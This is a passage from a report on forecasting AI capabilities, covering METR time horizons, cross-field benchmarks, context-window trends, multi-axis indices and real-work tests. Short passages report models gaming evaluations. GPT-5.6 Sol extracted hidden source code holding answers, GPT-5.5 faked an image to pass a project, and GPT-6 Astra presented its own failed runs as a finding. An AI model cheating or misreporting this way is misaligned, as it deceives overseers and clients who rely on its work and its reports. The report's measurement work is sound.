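| 2023 onwards | Old | 165 days | 27 months |
| 2023 onwards | New | 131 days | 21 months |
| 2024 onwards | Old | 109 days | 18 months |
| 2024 onwards | New | 89 days | 14 months |

With 2023 as the starting year for both trends, the new tasks moved the projected date almost six months earlier, although AI itself had not changed. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

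Growth could also be faster than exponential. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper accepts in a later METR post that there is a good argument for this, since an AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But the data give little indication of how quickly the doubling time would shorten. In a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing the setting for this can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

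Holding out data is a way to choose between curves. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each to the early results, measured the error over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated. On the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of maths tests, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test showed that progress had sped up but could not determine the new rate.

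METR's early trend estimates can be checked against a model released a year later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. METR's paper the next month gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and suggested that it might have shortened to four months in 2024. After a year, 60 minutes would grow to 3.3 hours at the seven-month rate and to eight hours at the four-month rate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Only the four-month projection falls within that interval, which is decent evidence against the seven-month rate, but a single model with such a wide interval can't show whether four months is right or still too long.

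### When the test runs out of hard tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so there were few failures to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

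| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's range |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the difference between rules equals a year and a half of progress. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so it isn't the fair compromise it seems to be.

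METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't then count the model as evidence that the trend continued.

The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. People had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that METR rated at eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. If these long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the latest horizons are up to twice as long as they should be, and part of the recent speed-up comes from the error in task lengths.

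METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended.

### Nine benchmarks in different fields

In a July 2025 study, METR examined whether the trend in software also holds in other domains. The researchers used nine existing benchmarks and ran almost no new tests. They found or estimated how long the tasks take people, then calculated which horizon would produce each model's published score.

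| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None |

METR warns that any single row is noisy. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR has to assume the usual slope of 0.6. Suppose a model scores 30% on tasks that take people two minutes. Its horizon is 45 seconds if the slope is 0.6, but 17 seconds if the slope is 0.3.

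The method fails for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Assuming typical lengths of one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.14, and METR does not calculate horizons for a benchmark if most models have slopes below 0.25. Extending this curve gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, although the model gets about a third of questions wrong on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

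Irrelevant footage doesn't seem to explain the weak link between a video's length and a model's success rate. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that relevant part, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Price is also a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. Before extrapolating any time horizon, a forecaster should check that longer tasks are harder for the models.

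### Computer use since 2025

METR found no field in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. It expected that even in fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. Computer use was the main example of such a field, and METR said it could not tell from one field whether weak areas catch up or stagnate.

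As of March 2025, computer-use horizons were about two minutes, roughly 50 times shorter than those in software. Reaching the software horizon of that date would take 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. If the same rate had continued, the computer-use horizon would have reached 32 minutes by July 2026. A model with that horizon would succeed on 92% of two-minute tasks, so a test of very short tasks would be close to saturated by then.

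The harder OSWorld 2.0 is more informative. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6% on it in July 2026. With a slope of 0.6, that success rate implies a horizon 2.7 times as long as a typical task. The model would match METR's expectation if a typical task takes a person about 12 minutes, and exceed it if the tasks are longer. The limit of 500 steps per task suggests that many of them take longer than 12 minutes.

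This fits catch-up growth better than stagnation, but the check is rough because it combines two versions of a benchmark and takes its slope from software tasks. Part of the weakness may also have been easy to fix. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and a model that learns to click accurately improves on almost every task at once. Physical work has no such obvious fix. The METR author estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

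### The failed forecast for context windows

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50. The longest window in its data was Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens, in April 2025. Continuing the trend for a year gives 300 million tokens in April 2026, and even the low end of the interval gives 100 million. GPT-5.4, one of the leading models in April 2026, accepts one million.

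The warning was already in the data. These are the record-setting windows from June 2023 on.

| Date | Model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |

The record grew 62-fold in the first 11 months and fivefold in the next 11. A forecaster who held out the last year and extended the 30-fold trend from May 2024 would have predicted about 38 million tokens for April 2025, nearly four times the true figure. Without Llama 4 Scout, the record would not have risen. Google's context window shrank from two million tokens for Gemini 2.0 Pro to one million for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

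Epoch AI's choice of models also made the slope steeper. It kept every model whose context window was among the ten longest at its release. Its dataset had so few models at the start of the period that almost all of them qualified, including some with windows of only 4,000 tokens. A line from Claude 2 to Llama 4 Scout rises 14-fold a year, less than half as fast as Epoch AI's trend.

Cost probably explains much of the slowdown. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so an input 300 times as long needs about 90,000 times as many comparisons. Developers have methods that need fewer comparisons, but users still pay for every token. At Claude Opus 4.7's price of $5 per million tokens, a prompt of 300 million tokens would cost $1,500. The trend would have passed two billion tokens by November 2026, and a prompt that long would cost more than $10,000.

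The other likely reason is weak demand. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb, 300 million tokens is between 450,000 and 900,000 pages. Some companies have archives and codebases of that size, but an agent can search them with tools and read only what it needs. A longer window also helps less if the model can't use it well, and Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell below 80% after a few hundred tokens. In 2023 and 2024, windows grew from too short for a book to long enough for several, and few buyers needed another thirtyfold increase.

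### What must continue for time horizons to grow

The same questions apply to METR's trend, but the answers are more favourable. Demand is strong because a longer horizon lets an agent take over more valuable work. The supply of progress is harder to judge. It depends on computing power, research, and tasks that a program can check, since reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

AI may itself be changing how much research gets done. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how fast the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the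 use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident about that.

If this is right, a line fitted to 2024 and 2025 data underestimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and will continue to do so for as long as AI keeps speeding up research. Outsiders can't check the finding, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because growth that depends on spending slows when budgets stop rising, while growth from AI-assisted research could continue for longer.

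### Predicting one skill from a few shared ones

Some axes have too few results to extrapolate a trend from them alone. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argued that a forecaster can predict a model's score on such an axis from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. They collected results for 77 open models from 21 families (models of different sizes that share a training recipe). Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variance in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%.

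Their method has two equations:

log-odds of the new score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S = θ × log(training compute) + ν

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components, which Ruan and colleagues describe as general ability, reasoning and programming. The first equation is the same for all models. In the second, each family has its own θ and ν, because some training methods turn compute into ability more efficiently than others.

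For example, suppose the log-odds of success on an agent benchmark are 0.8 × general ability + 0.5 × programming − 3. A model with a general ability of 2 and a programming ability of 1 has log-odds of −0.9 and should succeed 29% of the time. Its successor, with values of 3 and 2, should succeed 60% of the time. The forecaster can calculate this before anyone runs the benchmark on the successor.

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach by fitting it to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. It worked even on arithmetic and word puzzles that earlier researchers had thought models learned suddenly at a certain size, and it beat predictions from compute or model size alone. They also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the far larger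 Llama 3.1 405B.

The most relevant result for separate axes is that Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from weaker models' results. Programming had a large weight in both predictions. This suggests that agent skills, at least in early 2024, were mostly a combination of skills that simpler tests already measured. But they tested these predictions on only the top tenth of the models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

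Later evidence is less favourable, since Kearns's statistical model predicted performance on unfamiliar tasks more accurately. Principal component analysis does not separate measurement error from ability, so the components fit the chosen benchmarks too closely.

The relation between skills can also change when developers change their methods. Reasoning models sped up progress on the ECI but not on WeirdML, the coding test that allows only five attempts. A formula fitted to earlier models would have predicted a speed-up on both.

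Comparing similar models shows how much a shared score leaves out. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, Claude Opus 4.6's one-point lead over GPT-5.2 should make its horizon about 15% longer. Lee points out that METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is twice as long for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5.2. However, the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that luck could explain the gap.

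Observational scaling laws are therefore better for filling in missing scores than for forecasting. They estimate a model's score on one test from its scores on others. To predict a date, the forecaster still has to choose how to extrapolate the shared components.

### Borrowing the trend of other axes

A forecaster can also borrow a growth rate directly. Suppose an axis has only a few results, which give a slope of 3.0 doublings a year with a standard error of 1.0. Better-measured axes average 2.5 doublings a year, and their slopes have a standard deviation of 0.8 around that average. If the new axis is like the others, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two figures:

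weight on own slope = spread² / (spread² + error²) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 1.00) = 0.39

estimate = 0.39 × 3.0 + 0.61 × 2.5 = 2.7

The standard error falls from 1.0 to 0.62, so borrowing helps here. How much it helps depends on how closely the other axes agree.

| Spread between axes | Weight on own slope | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 2.7 | 0.62 |
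| 3.0 | 90% | 2.95 | 0.95 |

When the slopes have a spread of 3.0, using the other axes reduces the error by only 5%. If those axes' slopes range from almost zero to six doublings a year, their average predicts any one of them poorly.

Borrowing a trend from other axes is least reliable when an axis has no results of its own, which is also when it is most tempting. The forecaster then has only the group average, so the likely error in the growth rate is the spread among the axes. With a spread of 0.8 doublings per year, a two-year forecast is uncertain by 1.6 doublings, or about a factor of three, in either direction. With a spread of 3.0, it is uncertain by six doublings, or a factor of 64.

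In METR's nine benchmarks, computer use improved about as fast as software and reasoning, so a forecaster could have applied their growth rate to it, provided the forecast started from computer use's own much lower level. The same rate would have greatly overestimated progress in self-driving. At three doublings a year, performance grows 64-fold in two years, but at the 0.6 doublings a year that METR measured for self-driving, it grows 2.3-fold.

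The average may be too high for an axis that nobody has measured, because the measured axes are probably not a representative sample. METR suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Most benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on.

A forecaster should use the trend on one axis to predict another only if both improve for the same reasons. At present, the most important factor seems to be whether a program can check the answers. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and that other work may not have had the same speed-up. METR's November update supports this caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology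 Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a lower level of ability, not necessarily slower growth, but they are a reason not to apply the coding trend to work that depends on judgement.

### From benchmark tasks to real research

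Forecasters most often apply METR's trend to real work in the same field, and AI companies have begun to publish data that can be used to check this. Naam used the link between the ECI and time horizons to predict 80% horizons, then compared them with internal records from two companies. He estimates the real horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, so the benchmark-based predictions were 33 and 41 times too long. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the predictions three or four times too long.

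Naam also argues that real horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports large gains between March and October 2026, which at first seems to contradict him.

| Time the task takes a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two claims are compatible. Fitting METR's formula to each column, with three hours and six hours as rough task lengths, gives these horizons.

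| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter. Success rose a lot on long tasks, which raised the 50% horizon but hardly moved the fitted 80% horizon. The 80% figures are very uncertain because each curve has only two points, and none are on tasks shorter than two hours, though the October figure is close to Naam's.

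The company's average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. To predict when agents can take over one of these jobs, a manager needs the trend for that job, at the success rate it requires.

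## Forecasting tasks that need several axes at once

Most jobs need several abilities, so a forecaster has to combine separate trends into one date. Averaging the dates on which each ability becomes good enough usually gives too early a date, because AI can't do the job until the last ability is good enough.

### Adding skills and multiplying them

Suppose a job needs three skills, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 73%. But if any one failure spoils the job and the failures are independent, the model completes it only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the time. A ten-point gain in any skill raises the average by the same amount, but a gain in the weakest skill raises the completion rate most.

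| Improvement | Average of the skills | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36.0% |
| First skill, 90% to 100% | 77% | 40.0% |
| Second skill, 80% to 90% | 77% | 40.5% |
| Third skill, 50% to 60% | 77% | 43.2% |

Now suppose each skill gains one unit of log-odds a year, and an employer wants the job done correctly 80% of the time.

| | Now | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| First skill | 90% | 10 months ago |
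| Second skill | 80% | Now |
| Third skill | 50% | In 17 months |
| Average of the three dates | | In 2 months |
| Average of the three success rates | 73% | In 5 months |
| Whole job | 36% | In 21 months |

The average date is 19 months too early. Even the date for the weakest skill is four months too early, because the other two skills still fail occasionally at that point.

Test designers distinguish two kinds of model for tasks like this. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, because the formula adds the skills together:

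log-odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

In a non-compensatory model, the task needs every skill, so the formula multiplies a separate chance for each:

P(success) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂))

As in item response theory, θ is an ability, d and b are difficulties, each a is the weight of a skill, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose the weights are 1, d is 2 and both b's are 1. Under the first formula, a lopsided system with abilities of 4 and 0 and a balanced one with abilities of 2 and 2 both succeed 88% of the time. Under the second, the lopsided system succeeds 26% of the time and the balanced one 53%.

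The right way to combine scores from several axes depends on the task. Reasoning can make up for poor memory, since a model that has forgotten an equation can sometimes derive it. But a model without audio input can't transcribe a song, however well it reasons. Some scoring rules, such as the harmonic mean in ATLAS, penalise a weak category without letting it alone determine the score.

### Four axes with people on the same scale

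The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added groups of people to the ECI's single scale. It explained that a model at the "Domain Expert" level matches experts only in accuracy on particular closed-ended benchmark tasks. The scale also fitted people badly. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, while even highly skilled non-experts score 22% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, which is below chance. Many models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles, so a single ranking can't fit both people and these models.

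In September 2026, the lab published an index with four axes. Each model, and each of nine groups of people, has four abilities, and each benchmark gives a positive weight to each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score a test-taker would get by guessing. The formula adds the abilities, so the index is compensatory, meaning that a high level of one ability can offset a low level of another. The lab fitted the formula with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate.

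The main difficulty was a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, about six per test-taker, and many different sets of axes explained those scores equally well. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first, applied strictly, is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second, applied more loosely, is that each new release in a model family improves on the last, by more if more time has passed.

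The table compares versions of the index by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. The last column is the difference in total log-probability from the final version, so lower numbers mean worse predictions.

| Version | Sets of axes found by repeated runs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 |
| Four axes, no assumptions | 2 | −107 |
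| Four axes, ordering of people only | 2 | −109 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 1 | 0 |

Four axes predict far better than one even without the two assumptions, which is good evidence that a single scale can't describe both models and people. The evidence for these particular four axes is weaker, because the runs produced the same four only after the lab added both assumptions.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. It forecast progress on each axis by extrapolating the rate at which record-setting models improved over an 18-month window.

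| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
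| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since the latest models have no scores | None |

None of these axes is tool use, context length or multimodality. The visual test VPCT, for example, ended up with the abstract puzzles.

The ten final runs gave consistent axes but different positions for the human groups. The forecasts above come from six of the runs. The other four place the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on the fluid one. By those positions, models will soon have passed every human group at agentic work but are still below the average person at puzzles. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well.

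### What the forecast dates are worth

The dates depend heavily on human results that nobody has measured. The lab's data contains no scores for domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, so experts' position on the fluid axis comes largely from the assumption that they are at least as good as generalists. That assumption doesn't specify how much better they are, if at all.

The committee of domain experts has only three scores. One is from FrontierMath, and the other two are rates of agreement between experts on finance and law tests, not test results. None of the three measures long agentic work, yet the lab projects that models will pass the committee on the agentic axis by mid-2027.

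The forecasts also assume that progress continues at its recent rate. If progress has sped up as much as METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data, an 18-month window includes older, slower progress, so the forecast dates are too late. The lab's 95% ranges extend years beyond its central dates.

Even an accurate date for each axis would not give the date for a job that needs all four. The lab tried a non-compensatory version of the index, in which strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another, but it did not converge on a stable answer. A version that allowed partial compensation converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results don't show that skills can compensate for one another at work, because a benchmark score averages over many questions that may need different skills, and a table that is 94% empty has few cases in which one missing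 skill would stand out. Results for individual questions would be a better test.

The order in which models pass the human groups across the axes is more reliable than the dates. In both sets of runs, science comes first and abstract puzzles come last.

### The chance that several axes are ready together

Forecasts for separate axes usually come with probabilities, and combining them requires an assumption about how the axes depend on each other. Suppose each of three axes has a 70% chance of reaching the required level by the end of 2028. The chance that all three do can be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

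To see where the limits come from, suppose three axes each fall short in 30 of 100 equally likely futures. If all three fall short in the same 30, they all succeed in the other 70. If no two fall short in the same future, 90 futures contain a failure and all three axes succeed in only 10.

| How the axes are related | Chance that all three are ready |
|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 70% |
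| Progress has a correlation of 0.7 (normal distribution) | 53% |
| Two equally likely futures: each axis has a 90% chance in one and 50% in the other | 43% |
| Independent | 34% |
| No two ever fail together | 10% |

The fourth row is 0.7³. The third row is based on two possible futures, for example one in which investment continues and one in which it dries up. The axes are independent within each future, so the joint chance is the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³.

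In the pure form of the deep explanation, one underlying ability drives every score. The joint chance is then close to 70%, because growth in that ability that is fast enough for one axis is also fast enough for the others.

Even if developers work on each ability separately, as the contingent explanation holds, success on one axis may not be independent of success on another. All the projects may depend on the same investors and chip supply, which would push the joint chance above 34%. But if developers move a fixed number of researchers between axes, success on one makes failure on the next more likely, and the joint chance can fall below 34%. A forecaster who accepts this explanation still has to determine what limits developers' budgets.

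A joint forecast depends on whether unexpectedly fast progress on one axis comes with unexpectedly fast progress on the others, and estimating that correlation takes many years of trends. Epoch AI's median rank correlation between benchmarks in different categories is 0.68, close to the 0.7 in the table, but it measures whether models that are good at one thing are good at another, so it can't replace that estimate.

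Dependence between axes matters less if one axis is far behind. If the chances are 95%, 90% and 40%, the joint chance is between 25% and 40% whatever the dependence, so the forecaster should spend most of the effort on the third axis. Dependence matters a lot if the axes are level. If three independent axes each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2028, the chance that all three will be ready by then is only 12.5%. Each would need a 79% chance for the joint chance to reach 50%.

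### The argument that the last skill decides

According to the bottleneck argument, AI can't take over a job until it has every skill the job needs. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when METR had measured time horizons of about an hour. He answered that writing good prose is only part of the task. The model also needs context, such as what was said in a meeting last week and what the sender wants from the recipient. A company could easily give it access to a calendar, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems.

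Splitting a job into short pieces doesn't remove the bottleneck, because each piece depends on the context of the others and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure. For these reasons, Ho calls it absurd to conclude that an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, as it could if splitting removed the bottleneck.

A model may also have every other capability a task needs but not be reliable enough to do it. Ho calculated that a model with a one-hour time horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, although he warned that such extrapolations are rough.

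Some of the missing skills don't involve a computer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer. In most jobs, using a computer is one task among many.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

Researchers can avoid combining axes by testing AI on whole pieces of work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and was priced at $200. Trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. They can therefore reject a project for a single weak part, such as a house design that changes between two views.

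The best score on the index rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the ranking of 10 November.

| Model | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% |

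The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, says the score is doubling every three months. That matches the figures, but the recent part of the trend depends on one model, Fable 5.2, without which the doubling time would be about four months. A percentage also can't keep doubling. At three months per doubling, the best score would reach 80% in February 2027, but if it kept rising at its average rate since launch, measured in log-odds, it would reach 80% around the end of May.

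Better models account for only part of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests used stronger harnesses, in which a second agent criticised the first agent's work and the first revised it. The budget per project also rose, from $30 at launch to $50, or to $150 for Claude Fable 5, which is three quarters of the median price of a project.

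In the July results, success did not fall as projects took people longer, and may even have risen slightly. Models finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at shorter tasks such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. This supports the bottleneck argument, because it suggests that models often fail for lack of a particular skill, not because the work is long. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor tool for forecasting such a varied mix of jobs.

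Checking the work is also hard. The researchers built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover this. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track which models are ahead, but not how close they are to replacing people.

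The index leaves out physical work, contact with clients and projects that take a long time to assess, such as improving a website's search ranking, so Fable 5.2's 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Models may also rank differently on other work. Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it had a slightly lower pass rate on Agents' Last Exam, another test of agents (22.0% against 24.0%). Some of that gap came from Anthropic's safeguards, which sent certain tasks to a weaker model.

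### One employer's own tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave AI agents tasks from his job, and the agents failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to five categories of Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees, but a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

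A model can score 65% without producing any finished work because strong results on some criteria offset failures on others, whereas the manager's standard requires meeting every criterion. If a task had ten criteria and a model met each independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Meeting all ten half the time would require a 93% success rate on each. Real criteria aren't independent, and the models may have met mostly the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

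In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard either. The six included the two with the highest ECI scores, so leading on general capability was not enough to meet it.

### Filling the gap with people, tools or a different task

The reply to the bottleneck argument is that employers don't have to wait for AI to gain the last skill a job requires. A person can supply that skill, a tool can replace it, or the employer can redesign the job so the skill is no longer needed.

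Suppose the earlier model, which completes a job 36% of the time, is given a job that takes a person ten hours. If a person spends an hour checking the result and redoes the job after a failure, the expected time is 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 7.4 hours, a saving of 26%. Now suppose the person does the part that needs the model's weakest skill, which takes three hours. The model succeeds at the other two parts together 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the person still spends an hour checking and redoes those seven hours of work if it fails. The expected time falls to 3 + 1 + 0.28 × 7 = 6.0 hours, a saving of 40% with the same model.

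The time saved depends on how quickly a person can find mistakes. If checking took four hours instead of one, handing over the whole job would take 10.4 hours, longer than doing it by hand, and sharing it would take 9.0. Errors like the faked bathroom and the misread experiment take a long time to find because they look like finished work.

Epoch AI already shares some work in this way. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so the researchers removed that task from the evaluation and now partly automate it in their daily work. This has replaced part of several people's jobs, but nobody's whole job. Tools can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5 read charts much better when it could crop and analyse images.

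Redesigning the work takes longer, and Ho notes that automation has historically required a lot of redesign. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. These findings are consistent with clients building new kinds of work around AI instead of waiting for it to match each freelancer. But both companies benefit from that conclusion, and clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the economic question as AI's expanding capabilities against people's expanding comparative advantage, the work in which they remain relatively most useful.

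A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately when AI will do a job alone and when it will change how many people the job needs. The first date depends largely on the axis where AI is weakest. The second can come years earlier, and it depends as much on the cost of checking and reorganising the work as on any benchmark score.
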